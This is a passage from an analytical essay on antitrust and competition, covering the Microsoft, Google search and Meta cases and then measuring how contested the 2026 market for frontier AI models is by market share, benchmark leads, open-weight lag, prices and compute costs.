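The government settled in November 2001, and a new judge approved most of the terms a year later. Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for installing or promoting rival software, and it had to let them hide its browser icon. It also had to disclose technical information that other firms' programs needed to work with Windows, but it could still bundle other products with Windows. The restrictions were due to last five years, but the court extended parts of them until May 2011.

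The appeals judges required proof only that Netscape and Java were credible threats to the Windows monopoly, not that either would have broken it. They reasoned that a monopolist that eliminates a young rival should not benefit from uncertainty about whether the rival would have succeeded. That is a sensible rule for a court, but it means the case never established whether competition would have ended the monopoly if Microsoft had behaved lawfully.

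### Did the case make room for Google?

Microsoft could have obstructed Google in the early 2000s, because nearly everyone reached Google through Internet Explorer. It could have steered them to its own search page or paid computer makers to exclude Google, much as it had done to Netscape.

Those who think the case restrained Microsoft can point to several episodes. In 2006 Google paid the computer maker Dell to install its software on new machines, and the settlement barred Microsoft from retaliating against Dell. The same year Google complained to the authorities about the search box in Internet Explorer 7, which could send people to Microsoft's search engine by default. The Justice Department found that users could easily change the setting. In 2007 Microsoft agreed to change the search function in Windows Vista after another complaint from Google. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit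 had distracted him, and that without it people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Android. But he has an obvious reason to blame the lawsuit, and he was talking about phones.

The other view is that Microsoft missed the change. Google was answering most American searches by 2003, while Microsoft relied on other companies' search technology until early 2005. The settlement did not stop Microsoft from building a search engine. When it finally tried in earnest, it had the money, the browser and the default setting, but it still lost billions. Slivka's complaint that Microsoft put Windows ahead of everything else also explains its neglect of search without involving the courts.

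The dates favour the second view of how Google gained its lead, because the episodes of 2006 and 2007 came afterwards. They are less decisive about the earlier years, because Microsoft would have left Google alone whether it feared another lawsuit or thought search was unimportant. If Microsoft had dropped a plan to obstruct Google on legal advice, that would be good evidence of restraint, but Gates's remark about distraction is much weaker evidence. The case probably did more to limit what Microsoft could do once it noticed Google than to create Google's opportunity.

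### Buying the challenger

A leader can also remove a threat by buying it. Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in 2006, and Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cleared both of Facebook's purchases and did not challenge them until 2020. Its complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

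Nobody knows whether any of the three would have displaced its buyer. Instagram was growing very fast, but it had about a dozen employees and no revenue. YouTube was spending heavily on bandwidth and risked copyright lawsuits, so it might have failed without Google's money and lawyers. Public rules favoured the buyer here, as *Digital Platforms and Antitrust Law* (Hylton, 2019) explains. American law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and from copyright claims if they remove infringing material once someone reports it. Without these protections, the cost of monitoring would grow with the platform and discourage expansion.

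The wider worry is that some companies never start. Some investors speak of a "kill zone" around the largest firms, where a start-up is not worth funding because the leader will copy it or buy it cheaply. But the prospect of a purchase can also attract investors. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of becoming an independent firm worth $300 million. It is worth $15 million on average, so investors fund it. If they expect the leader to copy it and the chance falls to 1 percent, it is worth only $3 million and they don't. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the leader buys it for $100 million, the average rises to $13 million and it is worth funding again, but the leader is then ten times as likely to buy the start-up as to face it as a rival.

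The evidence on whether acquisitions by large technology firms discourage investment in start-ups is mixed. In *Kill Zone* (2020), Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales found that after a small number of large purchases by Google and Facebook, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 percent over three years, compared with the rest of the software industry. They suggest that early users hesitate to adopt a new service if they expect the leader to absorb it or its best features. But firms often make large purchases when a type of product is already mature, so investment might have fallen regardless. *Big Tech platform acquisitions of start-ups and venture capital funding for innovation* (Prado and Bauer, 2022) examined several hundred purchases by the five largest American technology firms and found that funding in the same fields rose for a while afterwards. Crandall and Hazlett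 also think there is little evidence that the platforms' mergers caused harm.

Both results could be true. Most acquisitions are small and let investors cash out, while a few very large ones may signal that the leader will be hard to displace. Neither study separates investment in start-ups that aim to replace the leader from investment in those that aim to be bought by it, and only investment in would-be replacements supports the argument about challengers.

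Search is the best candidate for a real kill zone. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the Google case that Internet search was Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone" for venture funding. Microsoft competes with Google in search, but the court accepted his point.

### Google's payments for defaults

The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024. Google had shared its advertising revenue with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers in return for being the default search engine. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *DC District Court Finds Google Monopolized Markets for Online Search* (2024), these agreements left Google with around 90 percent of searches and let it charge more for text advertisements than it could have in a competitive market. JD Supra, a legal news site,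 reported that Google's exclusive contracts covered about half of the search market.

Google argued in its defense that people had switched search engines before when they were unhappy with the results, as they did when they left Yahoo (The Star, *Google illegally maintains monopoly over Internet search, US judge rules*, 2024). Judge Mehta agreed that Google had the best search engine, but he wrote that if there was real competition, it had not appeared in "familiar ways, such as fluid market shares, lost business, or new entrants" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024).

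He also noted that Bing had 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. That figure probably overstates the effect of defaults, because people who prefer Google can use Chrome, and those who stay with Edge may not mind Bing. But Google evidently thought defaults were valuable. It complained about Microsoft's default in 2006, and by 2021 it was paying more than $26 billion a year for distribution.

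Judge Mehta announced the remedies on 2 September 2025 in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser, voice assistant and Gemini chatbot. Google must share some search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results and advertisements while they develop their own. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android, and he let it keep paying for default positions. The judgment lasts six years.

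Mehta's reasons for allowing the payments show how hard it is for a court to restore competition. A ban might help rivals, and one government expert predicted that they could gain 31 percent of searches, but Mehta found the estimate too speculative. Apple and others might keep Google as the default even without payment because their customers like it, which would save Google about $20 billion a year on Apple alone. Distributors that chose another search engine would probably earn less. Mozilla feared that the lost revenue could put its Firefox browser out of business, which would remove a competitor from the browser market.

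The other reason was generative AI. No witness at the first trial, in 2023, had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but it was central to the first witness's testimony at the remedies hearing. Mehta wrote that companies developing AI products were already better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. For the time being, he preferred "to allow market forces to do the work", and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not return.

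The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* took the episode as proof that innovation moves faster than the courts. The timing partly supports this, since ChatGPT appeared before any ruling. But Mehta found that no rival had yet taken market share from Google in search. The AI companies also had some help getting distribution. Days before the remedies hearing began, Google signed a new agreement with Samsung that left the phone maker free to work with other search engines and AI services.

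In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the December opinion accompanying the final judgment, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia extended the remedies to AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. He named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should easily be able to prove each year that they still qualify for help. If ChatGPT eventually displaces Google, data that the court made Google share may be part of the reason.

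Others think the remedies are far too weak. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that two judges found that Google broke the law but left its means of doing so in place. Vaheesan's institute filed briefs supporting the government. The second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined in September 2026 to make Google sell parts of its advertising technology business. Federal agencies had by then failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

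### TikTok and the case against Meta

The third failure was the FTC's case over Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency argued that Meta had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and kept it by buying its challengers. It counted only Snapchat and MeWe, a very small service, as competitors, because people used them to keep up with friends.

Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that market definition on 18 November 2025. His opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) explains that friends' posts now account for only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram. They spend most of their time on both apps watching videos, largely from strangers, much as they do on TikTok and YouTube. To see whether people treated the apps as substitutes, he considered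 what they did during a Meta outage in 2021, India's ban on TikTok and TikTok's brief shutdown in the United States.

Boasberg measured market share mainly by time spent, because companies compete for the attention of people who have several free apps. Meta had about 30 percent of a market that included TikTok and YouTube. Without YouTube, the FTC's expert, the same Hemphill who wrote about disruptive incumbents, put Meta's share at 54 percent, down from an estimated 58 percent in 2022. Its share of daily users was 62 percent. American courts rarely find a monopoly below about 65 or 70 percent, so Meta would have won whether or not the market included YouTube.

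The ruling depended heavily on timing. The FTC sued under a law that lets it seek an order only against a current or imminent violation, so it had to show that Meta was a monopolist in 2025. Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had been one earlier, or whether buying Instagram had harmed competition. His decision is compatible with Meta having held a monopoly for most of the 2010s and then lost it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* quoted law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who thought the choice of date could be a ground for appeal.

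| | Google search | FTC v. Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | About 90% of searches | About 30% of time spent, or 54% without YouTube |
| Trend in the share | Hardly changed for years | Falling slowly |
| New rivals | None in traditional search, but AI chatbots nearby | TikTok, from 2018 |
| Conduct at issue | Payments for exclusive default positions | Purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Ruling | Illegal monopoly | No monopoly at present |
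| Remedy | Limits on contracts, data sharing, no breakup | None |

The Google search and Meta cases are both on appeal. In the search case, the government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google pay to be the default, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that allowing these payments would leave Google "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For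 Search Appeal*. The FTC was still pressing the court in October to revive its lawsuit against Meta, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

### How much competition did by itself

TikTok is the clearest example of a challenger that succeeded without help from American authorities. No court opened Meta's network to it, and Congress passed a law in 2024 to force its sale or ban it. Challengers in search most clearly failed without such help. For more than a decade, Google had an excellent product but also paid to keep rivals away from users, and no new search engine made any headway. A different kind of product finally threatened Google, but it is too early to say whether that would have been enough without the court's intervention.

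Of the public measures, open standards and access rules are the most likely to have helped competition. They were in place before any firm dominated the markets built on them, and they worked for every newcomer without a lawsuit. The case that antitrust suits helped is weaker, except for the breakup of AT&T. In the Meta case, competition arrived while the agency was still preparing for trial.

Help from governments does not contradict the conclusion of the argument about challengers, which is that no firm will gain power beyond the reach of rivals, customers and governments together. But the premise that dominant firms always meet strong challengers is drawn from a world with public standards, access rules and antitrust courts, so it does not show what would happen if governments relied on the challengers and did nothing. Mehta came close to that approach when he treated the arrival of AI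 competitors as a reason to let Google's payments continue.

Courts are also slow. Even if the appeals court hears the search case in December 2026, more than six years will have passed since the government sued, and the disputed contracts were already old when it sued. Google could not use that time to escape the court's authority, but such a slow safeguard works only if a firm's lead can still be reversed when the court acts.

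## How contested is the market for AI models in 2026?

The AI companies whose arrival reassured Judge Mehta also compete with one another, and so far they have fought harder than search engines did. The broadest case for this view is CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), a report that the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for the trade association. RBB looked at evidence up to October 2026, found it consistent with effective competition, and preferred vigilance to broad regulation in advance. CCIA picks out these findings:

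- The top place on a widely followed coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months.
- In 2025 alone, 28 firms launched more than 90 models.
- 78 percent of companies use at least two families of models, such as Claude and Gemini, and 59 percent use at least three.
- On one major developer gateway, the three largest American developers together had about 72 percent of usage in June 2025 and 29 percent a year later.
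- Start-ups took about 63 percent of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent in 2024.

CCIA commissioned the report, which advises against rules that some CCIA members would have to follow. The figures may all be right, but several show less than they seem to.

The survey of companies, for example, counts any use, so a company that sends 95 percent of its work to one developer and tries out two others counts the same as one that divides its work equally among all three. The start-ups' revenue comes from applications, many of which run on a model bought from a large developer. Those start-ups can do very well without weakening the developers.

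### What a gateway leaves out

A gateway gives programmers access to many developers' models through one account. Switching models can be as easy as changing a line of code, so gateways attract the customers who are most likely to switch. Gateway data exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini through its own app, and companies that buy directly from a developer. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, notes that statistics from OpenRouter, one such gateway, also omit requests that customers pay for through their own accounts with a developer. More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States.

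The three developers may also have gained business while their share fell from 72 to 29 percent. If total usage on the gateway grew tenfold during that year, theirs quadrupled (10 × 29/72 ≈ 4). They would then have lost share as Netscape did, by winning too little of the new usage.

The gains went largely to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. On another gateway, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, these models handled about 11 percent of the text in April 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Their share was 56 percent in August, according to Kitson's (2026) *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. But in June, when their share was already 29 percent, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, so a fairly small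 group of heavy users may account for much of the change. Constellation Research also warns against treating one gateway as the market.

### Four kinds of market share

In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, the legal scholar Thomas (2026) examined how much anyone can learn from four measures of market share in this industry: revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, and developers usually charge by the token. Companies deliver models in so many ways that no source covers the whole market, and the partial sources use measures that can't sensibly be added together.

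The four measures disagree because each is incomplete in a different way. Revenue leaves out free users and companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines. Token counts treat cheap and expensive tokens alike. Closed models can't be downloaded, so Claude's share of downloads is zero however many people use it. A single download of an open model might serve one hobbyist or a million customers. Web traffic misses phone apps and models built into other software.

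Recent figures for each measure come from different sources. For revenue, the nearest substitute is a count of paying customers in *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), based on card payments by 174 million American consumers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. The download figures deserve some caution because they come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), which appeared on an automated news site. But *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) also found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in summer 2025 and then widened their lead. PPC Land reported web use from the Datos panel of desktop computers, and Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) estimated use on phones.

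| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American consumers who pay, April 2026 | OpenAI 2.4%, Anthropic 0.5%, any of four large providers 2.9% | Egan and colleagues |
| American desktop users, March 2026 | ChatGPT 34.8%, Gemini 16.1%, Claude 8.5% | PPC Land |
| Mobile assistants, December 2025 | ChatGPT about 78.5% | Charles River Associates |
| Tokens on one gateway, late November 2026 | Open-weight models 78%, closed models 22% | OpenRouter |
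| Spending on the same gateway | Closed models nearly 75% | OpenRouter |
| Downloads of language models, October 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen about 50%, Meta 5%, down from 30% | The Stochastic Parrot |

OpenAI looks dominant among paying consumers, about five in six of whom pay OpenAI. Its lead is smaller on desktop computers, and most downloads go to companies that few American consumers have heard of.

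Even on the same gateway, whether open or closed models lead depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. If closed models have 22 percent of tokens and 74 percent of spending, customers pay about ten times as much per token for them as for open ones. Much of the difference comes from agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. In October, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's, mostly because the agent resends its earlier work at every step. Customers care a great deal about price for this kind of bulk reading, which favors the cheaper open models.

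Even the ranking among closed models can change from day to day. *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's on 30 November, for the first time that year. The card-payment data probably understate Anthropic's position, because consumers bring in only about 20 percent of its revenue, compared with 60 percent of OpenAI's at the start of 2026. Nathan Lambert, who runs a public dashboard of open-model adoption data, calls the available measures "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

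The trends are a little clearer than the levels. ChatGPT's reach among American desktop users fell from a peak of 37.1 percent in September 2025 to 34.8 percent in March 2026. Gemini's rose from 10.4 to 16.1 percent between November and March, and Claude's rose from 5.3 to 8.5 percent in March alone. Fishkin, who worked on the study, said he would not be shocked if Gemini or Claude overtook ChatGPT within two or three years. All three companies can grow at the same time. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, estimated that 28 percent of people in 37 countries used the three chatbots' websites in January 2026, up from 18 percent a year before. It also found that hardly anyone uses another chatbot's website without also using one of these three.

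Thomas argues that when there are no reliable market shares, defining the market, measuring shares and judging market power merge into one direct inquiry into how competition works, much like the one Hovenkamp prefers for platforms. This will need more research, especially surveys.

### What paying customers do

Egan and colleagues found that the main AI providers retain only 20 to 45 percent of their customers each year, less than many other subscriptions do, and that more people switch around the release of a major new model. Using a model of demand, they also found that consumers differ a lot in how much they want AI but much less in which company they want it from, and that demand responds strongly to price. Providers therefore have little room to charge more than their rivals.

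Paying for several services at once is still common but has declined, because each service can now do most of what the others do and a second subscription adds less. This overlap is good for customers while the rivals are about equally capable, but Maurer and Huberman's model predicts a single survivor under these conditions. Low loyalty could also concentrate the market, because customers would quickly switch to a developer that was clearly better than the rest. Egan and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on this point, since a provider could gain market power if it reached a quality that its rivals could not match, which has not happened so far.

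### The size of the lead

Whether anyone is pulling away in quality is easier to measure than market share. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. This pace allows a rough conversion of a gap in points into a clock-time lead, meaning how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now:

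lead in months ≈ 12 × gap in points / 14

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with 169 points each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. On 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. A 5-point gain usually takes a little over four months, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 by 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places both models at the top of the index.

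Leads of this size are close to the margin of error. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it was less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and each score's uncertainty range was about 6 points wide. Epoch AI also revises scores as new test results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 3 points below its later score. Lee also found that the leader depends on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led it by 3 points in software engineering. The two models were about equal on realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

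The top AI model changes more often than the company that leads. In Epoch AI's table, 17 models set a new record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the leading company changed only nine times. Based on release dates, OpenAI led for 1,020 of the 1,183 days, or 86 percent of the time, Anthropic for 10 percent and Google for 3 percent. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

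Both sides of the debate can cite this record. No company held the lead securely, but for more than three years OpenAI nearly always regained it within weeks. Its longest period without the lead was 84 days, after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The autumn of 2026 looks more evenly balanced, though a few months are limited evidence.

### How far behind are the open and Chinese models?

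The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is nearly the same as China's lag. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that since January, open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. At the usual pace of improvement, 8 points would equal almost seven months instead of four, so the lag in months depends on how it is calculated.

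The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a score of 157. OpenAI had first passed that score a little over four months earlier, in March, with GPT-5.4 Pro.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found a gap of 4.4 months. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean the gap is shrinking, whereas Epoch AI found it growing slightly. Mozilla has an obvious stake in open software, and it describes its calculation as simplified.

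The true lag may be longer than any of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on tests with secret questions. Public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two, plausibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Correcting for this would turn a lag of four months into seven or eight. But the larger figure may be too high. The post notes that testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run a model badly enough to lower its score.

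A model four or even eight months old is good enough for most customers, so open models can limit what the leading firms charge for ordinary work. They limit prices much less for work that requires the best model. A lead of a few months could matter for more than sales only if using AI to do AI research lets the lead compound.

### Falling prices

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and about $6 in two years.

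Other estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary widely. CCIA cites a fall of more than 280-fold in two years for models as good as GPT-3.5, or about 17-fold a year. For models as good as GPT-4, it cites a drop from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to 40 cents at the end of 2025, which is less than fourfold a year. Mozilla's figure for models of that class, a 60-fold fall in 45 months, is the slowest at about threefold a year, though even that would be remarkable in most industries. These estimates cover different levels of ability over different periods, and prices tend to fall fastest in the first months after a breakthrough.

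On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell by 84 percent between early January and late November 2026. Part of that drop came from changes in what customers bought. They moved to cheaper open models, and their agents reread a lot of stored text, which developers charge far less for than new text.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than CCIA suggests, because a monopolist whose costs fall will also cut prices, as in the example based on Arrow's work. Better chips and software have made AI much cheaper to run, and some of the savings would have reached customers even without competition. To separate the effect of competition from that of lower costs, one would need to know the developers' profit margins on each model.

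Price cuts by the leading company are stronger evidence of competition, because the leader has the most freedom to charge what it likes. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called it considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, although it was better and up to 30 percent faster. Anthropic would have had less reason to cut the price if it had felt safe from OpenAI and Google.

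Prices can rise too. On 16 August the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first such increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. But DeepSeek cannot raise prices very far for a model it has already given away, because other companies can run it. OpenRouter counted 131 companies offering to run models in 2026, up from 78.

### A changing leader and a closed circle

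Every record in Epoch AI's table since March 2023 belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The three often overtake one another, but no fourth company has joined them since Anthropic first took the lead in February 2024. Two of the measures on Aoki's dashboard therefore give different results, with market mobility high and entry low.

Some challengers have come close to the record. The table compares selected challengers with the record on the day they released their models, when the gap was smallest.

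| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Record at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | July 2026 | 154.3 | 162.5 | 8.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 | 8.6 |
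| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 150.2 | 162.5 | 12.3 |

Meta in 2024 and xAI in 2025 were within a point or so of the record, which is no real difference on this scale. xAI reached that level within about two years of its founding, so a rich newcomer could reach the frontier at that time. By July 2026, both companies were more than 8 points behind. Neither was short of money, and a Chinese company with less access to advanced chips was ahead of both. The table covers only a few models, and Meta or xAI could catch up with a single good release, as Google did in October. Still, the gaps in July 2026 do not fit well with the claim that strong challengers keep reaching the top.

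Entry below the frontier is easy, since about 1.8 new models a day went live on OpenRouter in 2026. The 28 firms that launched models in 2025 compete for everyday work. But only the two or three companies near the frontier can compete closely enough to stop one developer from getting beyond everyone's reach, and the cost of compute helps explain why there are so few.

Three firms can keep one another in check for a long time, but one merger or one failed generation of models would leave only two.

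### Models that nobody outside can test

All these scores are for models that outsiders can use. Developers also have stronger, unreleased models that they are still testing, fear could be misused, or lack the computing power to serve to millions of people. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to paying customers but kept Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer restrictions, for groups it had vetted.

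The public record can be misleading about how close a company is to the frontier. In early September, Google's newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google gave to partners on 30 September and released to the public on 13 October, scored 166. At the frontier's usual pace, a nine-point gain takes nearly eight months. Google is unlikely to have made all that progress in about six weeks, so in September it was probably much closer to the leaders than its releases showed.

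Public leaderboards can also understate a developer's lead. If two developers' public models are level, but one developer releases its models as soon as it finishes them and the other waits six months, the second is actually about 7 points ahead. Outsiders cannot rule this out from a leaderboard, even if the leader changes often, because those changes depend on when each company chooses to release. The more a developer gains from using its best model internally, for instance in research, the less its public releases reveal about its lead.

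## Do compute and data give AI developers a stronger hold than Internet firms had?

Dozens of companies release AI models, but since 2023 only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had the most capable one. The usual explanation is that a frontier model takes more computing power and data than almost anyone else can get. If so, the next challenger will find it harder to start than challengers did on the early web. Google had raised about $26 million by mid-1999, and Facebook's first outside investor put in $500,000 in 2004. Training one frontier model cost more than $100 million in 2023.

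Money is only one of the differences, and several of the others help the challenger.

| | Early web | Frontier AI | Where a leader is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Thousands to tens of millions of dollars | Hundreds of millions to billions | AI |
| Cost of serving one more customer | Almost nothing | Small for a chat, large for an agent that works for hours | Web |
| Network effects | Strong in messaging and social networks, weak in search | Weak | Web |
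| Switching costs | Low in search, high where people kept their friends and contacts | Low for chat, higher for companies that have adapted their work to one model | Depends on the product |
| Data | Links, clicks and search histories | Text, code and users' reactions, some of which compute can replace | Unclear |
| Distribution | Windows desktop, portals, browser defaults | Phones, office software, cloud services | About the same |
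| Ease of imitation | Features were easy to copy, but a network of users was not | Rivals can train on a model's answers | Web |

A leading website such as YouTube could serve the whole world at little extra cost, but an AI developer whose chips are all in use, like an airline with full planes, has to turn customers away, raise its prices or slow its service. A shortage of chips therefore sends some of the leader's customers to its rivals, although it also hurts rivals that need chips of their own.

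### What it costs to make and sell a model

Economists use the term "foundation model" for a large model that companies can adapt to many tasks. Vipra and Korinek (2023) analysed the market for these models in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. A developer first spends a very large fixed sum on chips, data and staff to train the model. Adapting it to a particular use costs much less, and the customer often supplies the data, as a hospital might with its treatment records. Each answer then costs little to produce, so the average cost per customer falls as the developer gains customers.

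AI developers also benefit from economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than several firms can make one each. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code. A developer that sells to both travellers and programmers can spread its training costs over both groups, while a specialist has to recover them from one.

Scarce inputs add to the leader's advantage. Few people know how to build frontier models, and they prefer to work where chips are plentiful, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Several companies in the chip supply chain are near-monopolies. In February 2024 Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, though that figure excludes the chips Google designs for itself.

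Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among developers of less advanced models. A year later, GPT-4 had lost its lead. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of the study, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4 and reported that prices barely covered the cost of running them. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough.

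The worry about concentration persisted because markets for digital platforms had also gone through years of entry, price cuts and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few survivors. Fierce competition today doesn't rule out that outcome, because investors may be paying for the chance to back a survivor.

How much the cost of compute limits competition depends largely on whether the market grows as fast as that cost. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled each year for 15 years, and that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. At the same pace, a frontier model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2031. They note that this growth must eventually slow, since no industry can outgrow the whole economy for long.

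As an invented example of what happens in the meantime, suppose that customers together pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $3 billion a year. Ten equal developers can cover their costs. If that $3 billion triples each year while the $30 billion only doubles, there is room for six developers in the second year, four in the third and two in the fourth. If both amounts tripled each year, there would still be room for ten.

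### Why high costs can also help a follower

Economies of scale protect a leader from rivals that have to spend as much as it does, but much less from a follower that can match last year's model at a fraction of the original cost. The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| | Leader | Small rival at the frontier | Small rival that matches last year's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost per year | $3 billion | $3 billion | $300 million |
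| Customers | 60 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Development cost per customer | $50 | $300 | $30 |
| Cost of serving each customer | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Average cost per customer | $100 | $350 | $80 |

The small rival at the frontier can survive only if investors cover its losses. The imitator can break even by charging $80 a year. The leader has to charge $100 to cover its costs, so its customers must value the newer model at least $20 more than the old one. If half of them leave, the leader's average cost per customer rises to $150, and the remaining 30 million must value the newer model at least $70 more.

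Higher training costs make this problem worse for the leader. Suppose development costs triple for everyone and the imitator still pays a tenth as much as the leader. With the original customer numbers, the leader's average cost is $200 and the imitator's is $140, so the gap grows from $20 to $60. Large training costs are therefore a strong barrier only if imitation is slow, expensive or not good enough for the customers who bring in most of the money.

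Google and Microsoft can also recover the cost of a model through office software, advertising and cloud services, and can afford to sell the model at a loss for years.

### Who owns the chips

The largest technology companies spend far more than any company did in the early years of the web. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times what it was two years ago. AI accounts for most of the growth, though some of the money pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

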